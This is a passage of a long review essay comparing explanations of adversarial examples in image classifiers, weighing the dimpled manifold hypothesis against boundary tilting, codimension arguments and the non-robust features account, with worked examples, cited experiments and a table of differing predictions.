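The dimpled manifold paper describes adversarial examples as a "natural consequence of the mismatch between the tiny k and the large n". Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) had already centred their explanation on this mismatch in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. They call n − k the codimension, and argue that a higher codimension gives an attacker more directions in which to move off the data manifold.

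Their main theorem on this point concerns adversarial training. Suppose a manifold has k-dimensional volume V (its area, if k = 2) and contains N training points. A fully robust classifier has to be correct everywhere in the tube of points within ε of the manifold. An idealised version of adversarial training guarantees correct answers only inside balls of radius ε around the training points. If ε is small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself, the balls fill at most this fraction of it:

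π^(k/2) · Γ(½(n − k) + 1) / Γ(½n + 1) · ε^k · N / V

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the proof, assuming that no balls overlap overestimates their total volume, and placing an (n − k)-dimensional ball at each point of the manifold underestimates the volume of the tube. For fixed k and N, the bound approaches zero as the codimension grows.

For a surface, the bound simplifies to 2πε²N / ((n − k + 2)V). Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's artificial dataset PLANES consists of two parallel 20-by-20 squares 2 units apart, with 450 training points in all. With ε = 1, the balls cover both squares completely, but by the formula they cover at most 29% of the tube in codimension 10 and at most 0.7% in codimension 500.

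The theorem doesn't determine what a network does in the uncovered part, where it might still extrapolate correctly. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, classified all of PLANES correctly at every ε and codimension tested. Networks did not, even after adversarial training with ε = 1. Attacks still succeeded with perturbations smaller than 1, and the perturbation needed shrank as the codimension rose. Even with 6,498 training points, the networks were less robust than nearest neighbours with 450. A follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), allowed the attack to move each training point anywhere closer to its original position than to any other training point, instead of only within a ball. This raised a robustness score, where 1 is perfect, from 0.87 to 0.92 in codimension 500.

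Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the directions of the perturbations, three years before Shamir and colleagues did. Their second dataset, CIRCLES, has one class on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a surrounding circle of radius 3. In codimension 1, 88% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with 97%, 96% and 93% in codimensions 10, 100 and 500.

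These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. In 501 dimensions, practically every random direction is within 10 degrees of perpendicular to a curve. In codimension 1, only 11% of random directions are, so 88% is well above chance. But there the perpendicular direction leads straight to the other circle, so the old flat picture predicts the same result. This is possible because Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give each class its own manifold, so the direction from one class to the other can be off-manifold. In the dimpled picture, both classes share one manifold, so a direction perpendicular to it is also perpendicular to the direction of the other class.

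### Leaving the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the idea on images. They generated a dataset called FONTS by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, so they knew the manifold exactly. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD and searched for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image by its 50 nearest neighbours.

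Chance explains part of this result too. The search on FONTS kept the letter and typeface fixed and varied only six quantities, while each image had 784 pixels, so a random perturbation would also have been almost entirely off-manifold.

Their theoretical argument is more useful. Suppose a well-trained classifier has the same low loss everywhere on the manifold near an image. The loss then has zero slope in every direction along the manifold, so its gradient, if it isn't zero, must be perpendicular to the manifold. An attack that follows the gradient therefore leaves the manifold. The argument doesn't assume clinging or dimples, and it applies to any classifier with a sufficiently flat loss on the data. But it doesn't determine the gradient's length, so it gives the direction of an attack but not how far the attack has to go.

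Stutz and colleagues also searched for errors on the manifold, using a generative network for each class. These errors were much harder to find and involved meaningful changes, such as a missing tail on an 8. As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with test error, while that of ordinary attacks barely changed. The persistence of ordinary attacks is a problem for Tanay and Griffin's diagnosis, since more data should have reduced overfitting and straightened the boundary. It fits the claim that steep perpendicular gradients persist in networks that generalise well, but it is equally consistent with training simply leaving those gradients alone, as Melamed and colleagues later proved for data in a flat subspace.

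### The reply on novelty

The June 2021 version of the dimpled manifold paper cites none of these three works, though they were not obscure. In 2018, Stutz and colleagues called it "a widely accepted theory" that adversarial examples leave the data manifold, and cited Tanay and Griffin among the sources for this theory. Boundary tilting also had its own section in two surveys of the field, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) and *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020).

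The June 2022 version cites all three. Shamir and colleagues now acknowledge that others had investigated the perpendicularity of adversarial examples before them, and that this property had inspired several defences. On boundary tilting, they reply that Tanay and Griffin's model describes the decision boundary in simple settings, with only two classes forming two blobs of data.

This is a fair description of the mathematics and the experiments. Tanay and Griffin always separate two classes, their deviation angle makes sense only for a flat boundary, and all the classifiers they trained were linear SVMs. In *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, Tanay (2018) concedes that "this simple picture does not apply to state-of-the-art deep networks", whose boundaries are too convoluted to draw in a single plane.

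The reply is less fair to what Tanay and Griffin proposed. They present their central idea, that adversarial examples exist when the boundary lies close to the surface of the data, as one about classifiers in general. They warn that their drawing oversimplifies the highly non-linear boundaries of real networks, and they suggest that deep networks suffer from "a non-linear equivalent of boundary tilting". *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) took up this suggestion. It attributes the adversarial examples of deep networks to tilting along directions of low variance, and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. The objection about two classes is also odd, because Shamir and colleagues restrict their own discussion to two classes for simplicity. And the reply doesn't apply to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell or to Stutz and colleagues, who all studied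 non-linear networks.

Little of the 2021 hypothesis was therefore new. Shamir and colleagues themselves regard one of its three claims, the low dimension of natural images, as common knowledge. Tanay and Griffin had already argued that the boundary lies close to the data, and both of the 2018 papers had measured perpendicular perturbations. The original contributions are the dimpled shape, which lets a boundary stay close to the data when many clusters alternate, the two phases of training, and the idea that networks develop steep gradients because steep gradients make learning easier. The two claims of the 2022 version come almost entirely from these contributions. The revision made the hypothesis more original, but also more dependent on claims that the earlier work on tilting and codimension does little to support.

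## The non-robust features account and how it competes

Tanay and Griffin argued that a classifier's slopes are steep because it fits noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued nearly the opposite in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They claimed that networks respond strongly to tiny patterns because those patterns help tell the classes apart, in new images as well as training images. An attacker then only has to reverse the patterns to fool the network.

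### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature, for Ilyas and colleagues, is any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, and they write the two class labels y as +1 and −1. Their definitions are:

- A feature is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least ρ, for some positive ρ.
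- It is γ-robustly useful, for some positive γ, if the average is still at least γ after an attacker has changed every input, within a size limit, to make y·f as small as possible.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful and the average under attack falls below zero.

To illustrate the definitions, suppose images have two coordinates. Cats average (1, 0.1) and guacamole averages (−1, −0.1). Both classes are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. Either coordinate alone classifies 84% of images correctly, and after scaling both are useful with ρ = 0.71. If an attacker can move each image by up to 0.2, the first coordinate's value falls from 0.71 to 0.57, which is still positive, so it is a robust feature. The second coordinate's value falls to −0.71, so it is non-robust.

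The most accurate classifier divides each coordinate's average by its variance, which gives the score x₁ + 10x₂. It is right 92% of the time, but the average cat is only 0.2 from its boundary, in a direction almost entirely along the second coordinate. A classifier that ignored the second coordinate would have its boundary 1 unit away but be right only 84% of the time. Training for accuracy selects only for usefulness, so it favours the more fragile classifier.

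Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this setting and prove that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's Euclidean distance and the distance implied by the spread of the data. This partly answers an objection from Shamir and colleagues, who find it unclear what makes some features more robust than others. In the example, the second coordinate is fragile because the classes differ by only 0.2 in it, and predictive because images of the same class hardly vary in it. The analysis doesn't explain why photographs should contain patterns like this.

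### The relabelling experiment

The main evidence for the account is an experiment with a very surprising result. On CIFAR10 it went as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images and labels.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to the next one.
3. Use PGD to perturb the image, by a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
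4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and their new labels only.
6. Test the new network on clean images with their true labels.

To a person, nearly all the training labels in step 5 are wrong. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on a reduced ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish. The new networks did far better than guessing, which would give 10% on CIFAR10:

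| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images | Accuracy on clean images, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR10 version and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

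An attack can leave faint traces of the target class's robust features in the image, and these explain part of the result for random targets. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that such traces can account for an accuracy of at least 23.5%, out of 88%. The fixed rule gives a lower accuracy but stronger evidence, because a network that learns only from the visible objects, such as birds that are all labeled "cat", can fit the training set but will get nearly every clean image wrong.

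In a control experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the fixed-rule training set by attacking an adversarially trained network, which small perturbations seldom fool. A new network trained on this set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the swapped ones, so networks do learn the swap when the perturbations contain little predictive signal. With perturbations from the ordinary network, the figures were 43.7% and 16.2%. Something in those perturbations therefore outweighed the visible content of the pictures and was predictive on clean images the new network had never seen. This is hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's diagnosis of overfitting, since noise that one network happened to fit would not help another network classify the test set.

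### The dimpled explanation of the same result

Shamir and colleagues explain the fixed-rule result using only distances. The first network's boundary between cats and everything else passes ε below each cat and ε above each image of another class. If the rule turns birds into cats and cats into deer, the attack moves each cat down by 2ε, to ε below the boundary, and each bird up by 2ε, to ε above it.

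The second network trains on this warped sheet. Its boundary must pass below the raised birds, which are now labeled "cat", and above the lowered cats. If it again stays ε away from the training images, it runs at height ε where the birds were and at height −ε where the cats were, which is where the old boundary ran. Clean cats lie above it and clean birds below it, so the second network labels both correctly.

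The explanation depends on the second boundary keeping a distance of ε from each image, but the earlier sine example suggests that it needn't. With a = 20, the attack lowers the cat to (1, −0.1) and raises the guacamole to (3, 0.1), and the two swap labels. The old boundary separates them at a distance of 0.05 from each, but the flat boundary z = 0 also separates them, at a distance of 0.1 and without dimples. The clean images lie exactly on that flat boundary, so a network that learned it could classify them no better than chance.

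Gradient descent would do worse than chance here. Suppose the second network computes s·sin(πx/2) + a·z, and training adjusts both s and a from small random values. The network labels the clean images correctly if s is positive and swaps their labels if s is negative. Its score in favour of the assigned label is 0.1a − s for both training images, so every update raises a and lowers s, and s changes ten times as fast. Soon s is negative, and the network has learned the swap. This happened in the control experiment but not in the main one.

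Real networks have far more than two adjustable numbers, so the example doesn't refute the explanation, but it does show a gap in it. The second network needn't start with the first network's perpendicular directions, because it can learn from the perturbed images which way is "up" for cats. But this doesn't help it classify clean images if they all have the same height. It helps only if clean cats are already slightly higher than clean guacamole, in which case height is a useful non-robust feature.

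*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, an early comment on the experiment, had proposed, much like the dimpled explanation, that the perturbed images carry enough of the first network's behaviour for the second to copy it. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the images must transfer features rather than weights. They also pointed to a direct test by another commentator.

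Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that push one network toward a target class while keeping several separately trained networks at the true class. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with such perturbations, and the new networks' accuracy on clean images fell to roughly chance, 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule. Yet in a related test, these perturbations moved the attacked network to the target class 98% of the time. If crossing the attacked network's boundary were enough, the new networks should have learned from these perturbations too.

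A defender of the dimpled account could reply that these perturbations find narrow pockets in the boundary and miss the broad sheet. Some evidence supports this. When Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 86% of the non-transferring examples went back to their original class, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the target class. However, this reply defends the dimpled account only for perturbations that other networks also respond to, and the account does not explain why networks share such directions.

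### Why perturbations transfer

Shamir and colleagues hope that the common shape of the image manifold will eventually explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. But a common manifold only gives two networks the same perpendicular space, which has 2,944 dimensions in the CIFAR10 approximation. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√2944, or 0.018, in magnitude. If the networks' adversarial directions were random, a perturbation along the first network's direction would move the image only about 2% as far along the second's, and half the time in the wrong direction.

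Real networks agree far more than this. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that adversarial examples span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that the spaces for different models overlap substantially. Two random 25-dimensional subspaces of a space with hundreds of dimensions would share no direction.

The features account explains both the shared directions and their signs. If cat photographs contain slightly more of some fine pattern, any network trained on them can learn that more of it means "cat", and an attack that adds the pattern will work on every network that has learned this. Overfitting is again a poor explanation. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares it to expecting different hastily written programs to have the same bug.

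Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five architectures on a fixed-rule dataset made with a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network. Architectures that reached higher accuracy on clean images after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. Five architectures is a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if shared features cause transfer. Nakkiran's result also fits, since a new network learns nothing from perturbations that don't transfer.

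Not every adversarial example uses non-robust features. For each successful attack on a standard CIFAR10 network, Crawford and colleagues measured how much the perturbation changed the output of four other networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 3/255, about 40% of the examples changed the other networks' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. They call the examples that don't use features "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted in *Discussion and Author Responses* that vulnerability can also come from bugs, not only from the dataset. The features account is therefore weakest for very small perturbations, which a boundary close to the data should make possible.

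### Adversarial training: deeper dimples or different features

The two accounts differ most openly over adversarial training. Shamir and colleagues argue that it leaves the boundary much the same overall and mainly deepens the dimples. If an attack moves each image by 2ε, the new boundary has to pass about 2ε further from the original image. The distance to the boundary grows off the manifold and hardly changes along it, so the gradient turns toward the manifold. The sine example behaves the same way. When a falls from 20 to 1, the norm ratio R of a short step along the gradient at x = 1.5 drops from 18 to 1.35.

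Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network rely on different features. In the two-coordinate example, it would make the classifier stop using the second coordinate, lowering its accuracy from 92% to 84%. On CIFAR10, their adversarially trained network scored 90.8% on clean images, compared with 95.3% for the standard one.

Both accounts predict that adversarial training should make a network's gradients easier to interpret, and it does. Tsipras and colleagues reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the gradients of adversarially trained networks line up well with edges and other features that people notice. Researchers now call these perceptually aligned gradients.

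Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) measured the geometry behind this in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They trained CIFAR10 networks to many levels of robustness by three methods, including adversarial training, and used an autoencoder to find the tangent space at each image. They added random noise of a fixed size either along the tangent space or perpendicular to it, and recorded how much the output changed.

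Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to noise perpendicular to the manifold than to noise along it. As robust training increased, sensitivity to perpendicular noise fell steadily, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Beyond some point, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy fell steeply with it. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate levels of robust training, when the networks were still accurate but had become less sensitive off the manifold than along it. Naturalness was measured by how closely the gradients resembled the corrections a diffusion model makes toward realistic images.

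These measurements support the claim that robust training mostly changes the boundary's distance off the manifold. They give less support to the idea that steep perpendicular gradients make training easier. If networks needed such gradients to fit the data, removing them should have lowered accuracy considerably, but accuracy fell sharply only when the on-manifold sensitivity fell. Srinivas and colleagues explain that a penalty on the squared length of the gradient splits into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, and only the on-manifold part competes with fitting the labels.

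Another result, from Srinivas and colleagues, is closer to the features account. They argue that the gradient of an ideal classifier lies in the part of the manifold that carries information about the class, which they call the signal manifold. They added a letter A, irrelevant to the label, to MNIST digits and put noise on either the digit or the letter. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter, and adversarial training widened the difference considerably. Deeper dimples alone don't explain this, because they don't distinguish relevant from irrelevant parts of a natural image.

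Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took another image, chosen at random, and altered it until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original. They gave the altered image the original's label and trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. This network scored 85.4% on clean images and 48.2% under attacks of Euclidean length 0.25. Under the same attacks, ordinary training on the original images gave only 4.5%, and adversarial training gave 82.5%. On the features account, the new network is more robust than the ordinary one because its training images contain fewer non-robust features. It is not obvious why its dimples should be deeper, since it was not trained on adversarial examples.

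But the filtering is far from complete. Crawford and colleagues found that under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, a network trained on such filtered images kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks again used features that other networks shared, so non-robust features had come back. They conclude that features depend on how a network processes an image and not only on the dataset. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites work from 2023 which found that non-robust features are useful under supervised training but not across other ways of learning. Both findings count against the strongest version of the features account, in which the data alone determine what a network will exploit.

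Robust networks also do not necessarily classify images the way people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared 17 of the top-ranked robust ImageNet classifiers with human judgments of 1,008 images. The classifiers agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, well below the estimated human ceiling of 85.9% to 88.1%, and the more robust ones showed no sign of agreeing more. Neither account needs perfect agreement, but both sides tend to equate "robust" with "human", and this result limits how far they can do so.

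### Are the accounts complementary?

Shamir and colleagues describe the two accounts as "complementary rather than contradictory", one a geometric and the other a human-centred description of the same thing. They associate off-manifold directions with non-robust features and on-manifold directions with robust ones. Their evidence is the visual effect of attacks on a CIFAR10 image of an aeroplane. An attack restricted to the approximated manifold recoloured the plane and shortened its wings, making it look like a bird, while one restricted to the perpendicular directions produced low-level noise around the plane.

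Taken literally, the match fails, because a useful feature has to differ between natural images of different classes. If natural images lie exactly on a flat manifold, a quantity that depends only on the off-manifold position, such as the height z in the sine example, is the same for all of them, so it has zero usefulness. The curvature of a real manifold complicates this, but a direction that is off-manifold everywhere still can't carry information about clean images.

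Non-robust features affect how networks classify clean images. *Natural Jammers* identifies unmodified test photographs on which standard networks do worse than robust ones, and attributes these failures to non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with the larger patterns that robust features respond to. Natural images would contain these small patterns too. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that non-robust features also occur outside everyday photographs.

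The match is much better if natural images lie near the manifold rather than exactly on it. An autoencoder discards fine detail, and some of that detail may differ slightly but reliably between classes. Such detail would lie off the approximated manifold but still be useful for classification. The second coordinate in the two-coordinate example is this kind of detail. An autoencoder with a one-number code would keep the first coordinate and drop the second, and the shortest perturbation would leave its surface at 84 degrees, with a norm ratio R of 10. The boundary is a straight line, so it has no dimples.

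The accounts are compatible in this looser sense, but most of the explanation then comes from the features account. The slope is steep because the discarded detail predicts the label, not because steepness makes the boundary easier to bend. This is very close to Tanay and Griffin's view that the boundary leans into directions of low variance, except that it doesn't attribute the lean to overfitting.

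## The sceptics' case that the hypothesis is hard to test

A tilted boundary and a network that relies on fine predictive detail can each produce short, nearly perpendicular perturbations, so it is not obvious what observation would count in favour of dimples. Shamir and colleagues criticise earlier explanations of adversarial examples as vague and qualitative and present their own as testable. A sceptic can reply, drawing mostly on the paper's own text and figures, that its easily checked predictions are not new, and that its new ones concern a surface nobody can locate precisely enough to test them.

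### What was at stake in 2021

Shamir and colleagues test only one of the three testable claims in the 2021 version, the one about perpendicular gradients. They call the low dimension of natural images "essentially common knowledge". They say the closeness of the boundary is equivalent to almost any natural image having an adversarial example nearby, "which is known to be true".

The claim that the decision boundary lies close to the images is equivalent to the claim that adversarial examples exist close to them, which makes it much less interesting. If an adversarial example lies at distance d from an image, the boundary must cross the line between them, so it passes within d of the image. Conversely, if the boundary passes at distance d from an image, a point just beyond it is an adversarial example. The closeness claim therefore can't be false while adversarial examples exist, and it can't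 explain them because it only restates their existence in geometric terms.

The perturbations might not have been perpendicular to the image manifold, so measuring their direction was a real test. But none of the three claims involves dimples, and a flat boundary tilted steeply toward the data would satisfy all of them. On MNIST, the perturbations were less perpendicular than random directions would be. Shamir and colleagues suggest that this is because a linear classifier can already handle MNIST, which makes dimples largely unnecessary. This may be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result, and they give no rule for deciding in advance which datasets are too simple to require dimples.

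The 2021 version also contained bolder predictions that are not on its list of claims. For example, Shamir and colleagues wrote that the perturbations for many cat images have very similar lengths, because the boundary lies at a roughly constant depth below each cluster of cats. If the boundary were straight and tilted, the lengths would vary. With the classifier f = x + 20z, a cat at x = 1 is 0.05 from the boundary and a cat at x = 3 is 0.15 from it. A table of how much the lengths vary would have been a useful test, but the paper doesn't include one.

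They also expected training to reach the same best boundary from any random start, since passing above one cluster doesn't interfere with passing below another. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network while several separately trained networks still predict the true class, which counts against a strict reading of this prediction. The 2022 version omits both predictions, although they were among the easiest to check.

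### Whether the two phases repair the problem

The 2022 claim that training consists of a clinging phase and a dimpling phase partly addresses the difficulty of testing the hypothesis, because researchers can observe training and could find that it proceeds differently. In two or three dimensions, Shamir and colleagues draw the decision boundary after successive rounds of training. They acknowledge that nobody can do this for real images, so they track the average distance between the images and the boundary instead.

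The average distance from the images to the decision boundary is a poor guide to the boundary's shape. It falls both when a boundary follows the data closely and when a flat boundary gradually tilts toward the data. It also leaves out the gaps between images, where a dimpled boundary has to stay close to the manifold and cross it repeatedly.

The hypothesis is also hard to test because a random boundary in high dimensions is likely to start near the data. Shamir and colleagues concede this, and note that in their CIFAR10 experiment the initial distance is "already quite small". They don't specify how far the distance must fall for the boundary to count as clinging.

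Their description of the later phase has also changed. In 2021, Shamir and colleagues expected the shallow dimples to "have little effect on this average distance", and reported that it stayed roughly the same. In 2022, they reported that it fluctuated without falling further. In his 2023 lecture, Shamir showed it growing slowly and attributed the growth to the dimples. Each time, they presented the curve as support for the model. Slow growth is probably the most natural prediction, since deeper dimples put the boundary further from the images. But if flat, fluctuating and rising curves all fit the model, the curve can't test it until its proponents specify how deep the dimples should become. Shamir's predicted distance of about 1 would specify this depth, but he left its derivation out of the lecture for lack of time.

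### An error larger than the dimples

The more serious problem is measurement. Shamir and colleagues use an autoencoder's output surface in place of the real manifold, and they report how far its reconstructions are from the original images. In both versions of the paper, these distances are larger than the adversarial distances:

| Dataset | Mean distance to the adversarial example | Mean distance to the reconstruction | Reconstruction distance divided by adversarial distance | Reconstruction distance implied by the reported squared error |
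|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.30 | 7.88 | 26 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 38.76 | 260 | 3.9 |

A dimple under an image is at most about as deep as the adversarial distance. On ImageNet, that is about 0.15 units, while the reconstruction is nearly 40 units from the image. On CIFAR10, the average reconstruction is about 40% as far from its original as one image is from another, using the distances between images that Shamir gave in Heidelberg.

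An attack measures the distance from a real image to the boundary directly, but experimenters need the autoencoder to determine the boundary's shape between images. To show that the boundary passes just below the manifold at one point and just above it at another, they have to know the manifold's height to within a fraction of the dimple's depth, and an autoencoder with these errors can't provide that precision.

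The reported average distances are also inconsistent with the reported mean squared errors. The mean squared error averages the squared differences over all n entries of an image, so the distance should be about √(n × mean squared error). For MNIST, Shamir and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.00003, which gives √(784 × 0.00003) = 0.15, not the reported 2.1. For CIFAR10 and ImageNet they report 0.0001, which gives 0.55 and 3.9. An average distance can't exceed the value calculated this way, so the two sets of figures can't both be right if they use the same pixel scale. The reported distances imply squared errors roughly 100 to 200 times higher than those reported. Dividing a batch average by the batch size a second time could produce such a discrepancy, but that is only a guess.

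If the squared errors are the correct figures, the objection fails for MNIST, where the reconstruction would be much closer to the image than the adversarial example is. It still holds for photographs, because the reconstruction would be almost twice as far from the image as the adversarial example on CIFAR10, and 26 times as far on ImageNet.

For CIFAR10 and ImageNet, Shamir and colleagues also trained the autoencoder on only two arbitrarily chosen classes, aeroplanes and cars in the first and goldfish and white sharks in the second. Yet their CIFAR10 examples include attacks that turn aeroplanes into birds and ships, classes the autoencoder wasn't trained on. A change that makes an aeroplane look more like a bird may lie along the real manifold but be missing from the autoencoder's 128 directions, in which case the method would count it as off-manifold. The autoencoder must capture some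 such changes, though, because the on-manifold part of one aeroplane-to-ship attack colours the grass blue, like the sea.

A better autoencoder would reduce these errors, but there is no exact answer to check it against. Koulakis and Seibold call the geometry of real-world datasets "only coarsely estimable", which is why they built a benchmark for studying data geometry under controlled conditions.

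### Is the local orientation enough?

Shamir and colleagues have a reasonable defence, because they use the autoencoder only to find the manifold's "local orientation". They compute the tangent space at the reconstruction and apply it at the original image. An error in position therefore doesn't matter as long as the estimated and real surfaces are parallel. For example, if the real data lie on a horizontal sheet at height 0.5 and the autoencoder puts the sheet at height 0.9, the vertical direction is still off-manifold.

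This protects the measurement of perpendicularity, but it doesn't help with the depth or shape of the dimples. A small error in position also doesn't guarantee that the two surfaces are parallel. Suppose the real data lie on the rippled curve z = 0.1·sin(10x), and an autoencoder smooths the ripples into the line z = 0. The line's height is never wrong by more than 0.1, but the curve slopes at 45 degrees where it crosses the line. A vertical perturbation there is exactly perpendicular to the line, so the measured norm ratio R is infinite, while its true value is √2, or about 1.41.

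The autoencoder may also miss whole dimensions. Shamir and colleagues say that their approximation may overestimate k, in which case the real perturbations would be even more perpendicular than measured. But in an appendix to the 2022 version, they allow that the autoencoder's dimensions could be "a subset or a superset" of the real ones. A subset would make the perturbations look more perpendicular than they are. This is plausible because the reconstruction errors are large, and some of the detail that the autoencoder loses presumably varies from one natural image to another.

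The same uncertainty makes failed predictions hard to interpret. On the dimpled account, projecting an attacked image back onto the manifold should undo the attack. But Shamir and colleagues write that removing some of the extra dimensions only partially removes the perturbation, because nobody can define the manifold precisely enough. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) also notes that reducing the dimension of the data does not give the robustness one would expect. Without the real manifold, it is hard to determine whether the approximation or the theory is at fault.

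Experiments on surfaces of known shape avoid this problem. The 2021 version includes several, using 128-dimensional surfaces in a 3,072-dimensional space, but the 2022 version replaces them with experiments on lines and planes in two and three dimensions. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) adds auxiliary axes to the input so that the experimenter knows some of the extra directions exactly. The trained model achieved high accuracy by developing steep loss gradients along these axes, and projection neutralised the attacks. This is decent evidence that networks can use spare dimensions in the way Shamir and colleagues propose, and it doesn't depend on an autoencoder. However, it doesn't establish that the perpendicular directions of ordinary photographs play the same role. The hypothesis is therefore testable, but the cleanest tests use artificial data rather than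 the natural images it is meant to explain.

### Kilcher's critique and other models of the same facts

Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, published an early critique on 27 June 2021. In the description of the 74-minute video, he says that he disagrees with the paper, but that he is no authority and is only giving his own opinions. He presents an alternative he calls "The Stretchy Feature Model", spends about ten minutes on the experimental evidence, and asks whether Shamir and colleagues have debunked Goodfellow's claim. He also links to his replication code.

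Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a more recent explanation of the same basic facts in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They consider the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. According to a review in the newsletter mindthemanifold, this set has about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions on CIFAR10, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class as people perceive them. Since the "cat" set fills so much of the space, almost any picture of a dog or an aeroplane is very close to it. This explains why short perturbations are enough to change the network's answer, whether or not the boundary has dimples.

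*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (2026) attributes fragility to incomplete training. Gradient descent learns slowly in directions where the data vary little, so the network may never properly learn the subtle features it needs there. This is close to the opposite of the claim that training develops steep off-manifold gradients because they help. The slow growth in distance that Shamir showed in 2023 fits both explanations, because either deepening dimples or gradual learning of those features could produce it.

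### Where the accounts predict different things

A useful test looks for something that the rival accounts do not also predict. For example, in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives a large weight to a coordinate with no predictive value on natural images. An attacker could fool it by making the coordinate slightly positive or slightly negative. A new network trained on the perturbed images would then do badly on the true data, so the relabelling experiment would fail. The height z in the sine example is a coordinate of this kind, but Shamir and colleagues predict that the experiment succeeds.

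Another good test would be to add an input that has the same value in every training image. Shamir and colleagues expect networks to exploit spare dimensions like this one, whereas Tanay and Griffin found that the decision boundary didn't tilt into directions in which the data don't vary. A constant input also can't be a useful feature. Random starting weights give the network's output some slope along the new input, so the experimenter has to compare the slope before and after training. The constant also has to differ from zero, because gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input.

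Researchers could also tell the accounts apart by checking when in training the decision boundary approaches the data. The overfitting that Tanay blames for the tilt usually sets in late, whereas clinging should happen early.

Several entries in the table are inferences from the logic of each account. The tilting column describes the straight boundaries that Tanay and Griffin analysed, and a non-linear version of the tilting account could match more of the dimpled column.

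| Observation | Dimpled manifold | Boundary tilting | Non-robust features | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny perturbations change the label of almost every image | Yes | Yes, with a steep lean | Yes | All agree |
| Perturbations are nearly perpendicular to an approximate manifold | Yes | Yes, with a steep lean | Yes, if the autoencoder drops predictive detail | All agree |
| Attacks on nearby images of opposite classes point in opposite directions | Yes | Yes | Yes, one adds a pattern and the other removes it | All agree |
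| Perturbation lengths within one class | Nearly equal | Proportional to each image's score | Vary with the strength of the pattern | Differ |
| Boundary near alternating clusters | Weaves above and below the data | Straight, so it can't separate them | No definite prediction | Differ |
| When the boundary approaches the data | Early in training | Late, as the classifier fits noise | As the network learns fragile patterns | Differ |
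| Slope along an added constant input | Training increases it | No lean develops | No reason to increase | Dimpled account differs |
| Effect of more training data | Perturbations stay short | Perturbations grow longer | Perturbations stay short | Tilting differs |
| New network trained on perturbed, relabelled images | Learns the true classes | Does not learn them | Learns the true classes | Tilting differs |
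| Perturbations fool other networks | Unexplained | Only if the networks fit the same noise | Yes, through shared features | Differ |
| Effect of adversarial training | Deepens the dimples | Reduces the tilt | Changes which features the network uses | Differ |

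## Does training pull the boundary toward the data?

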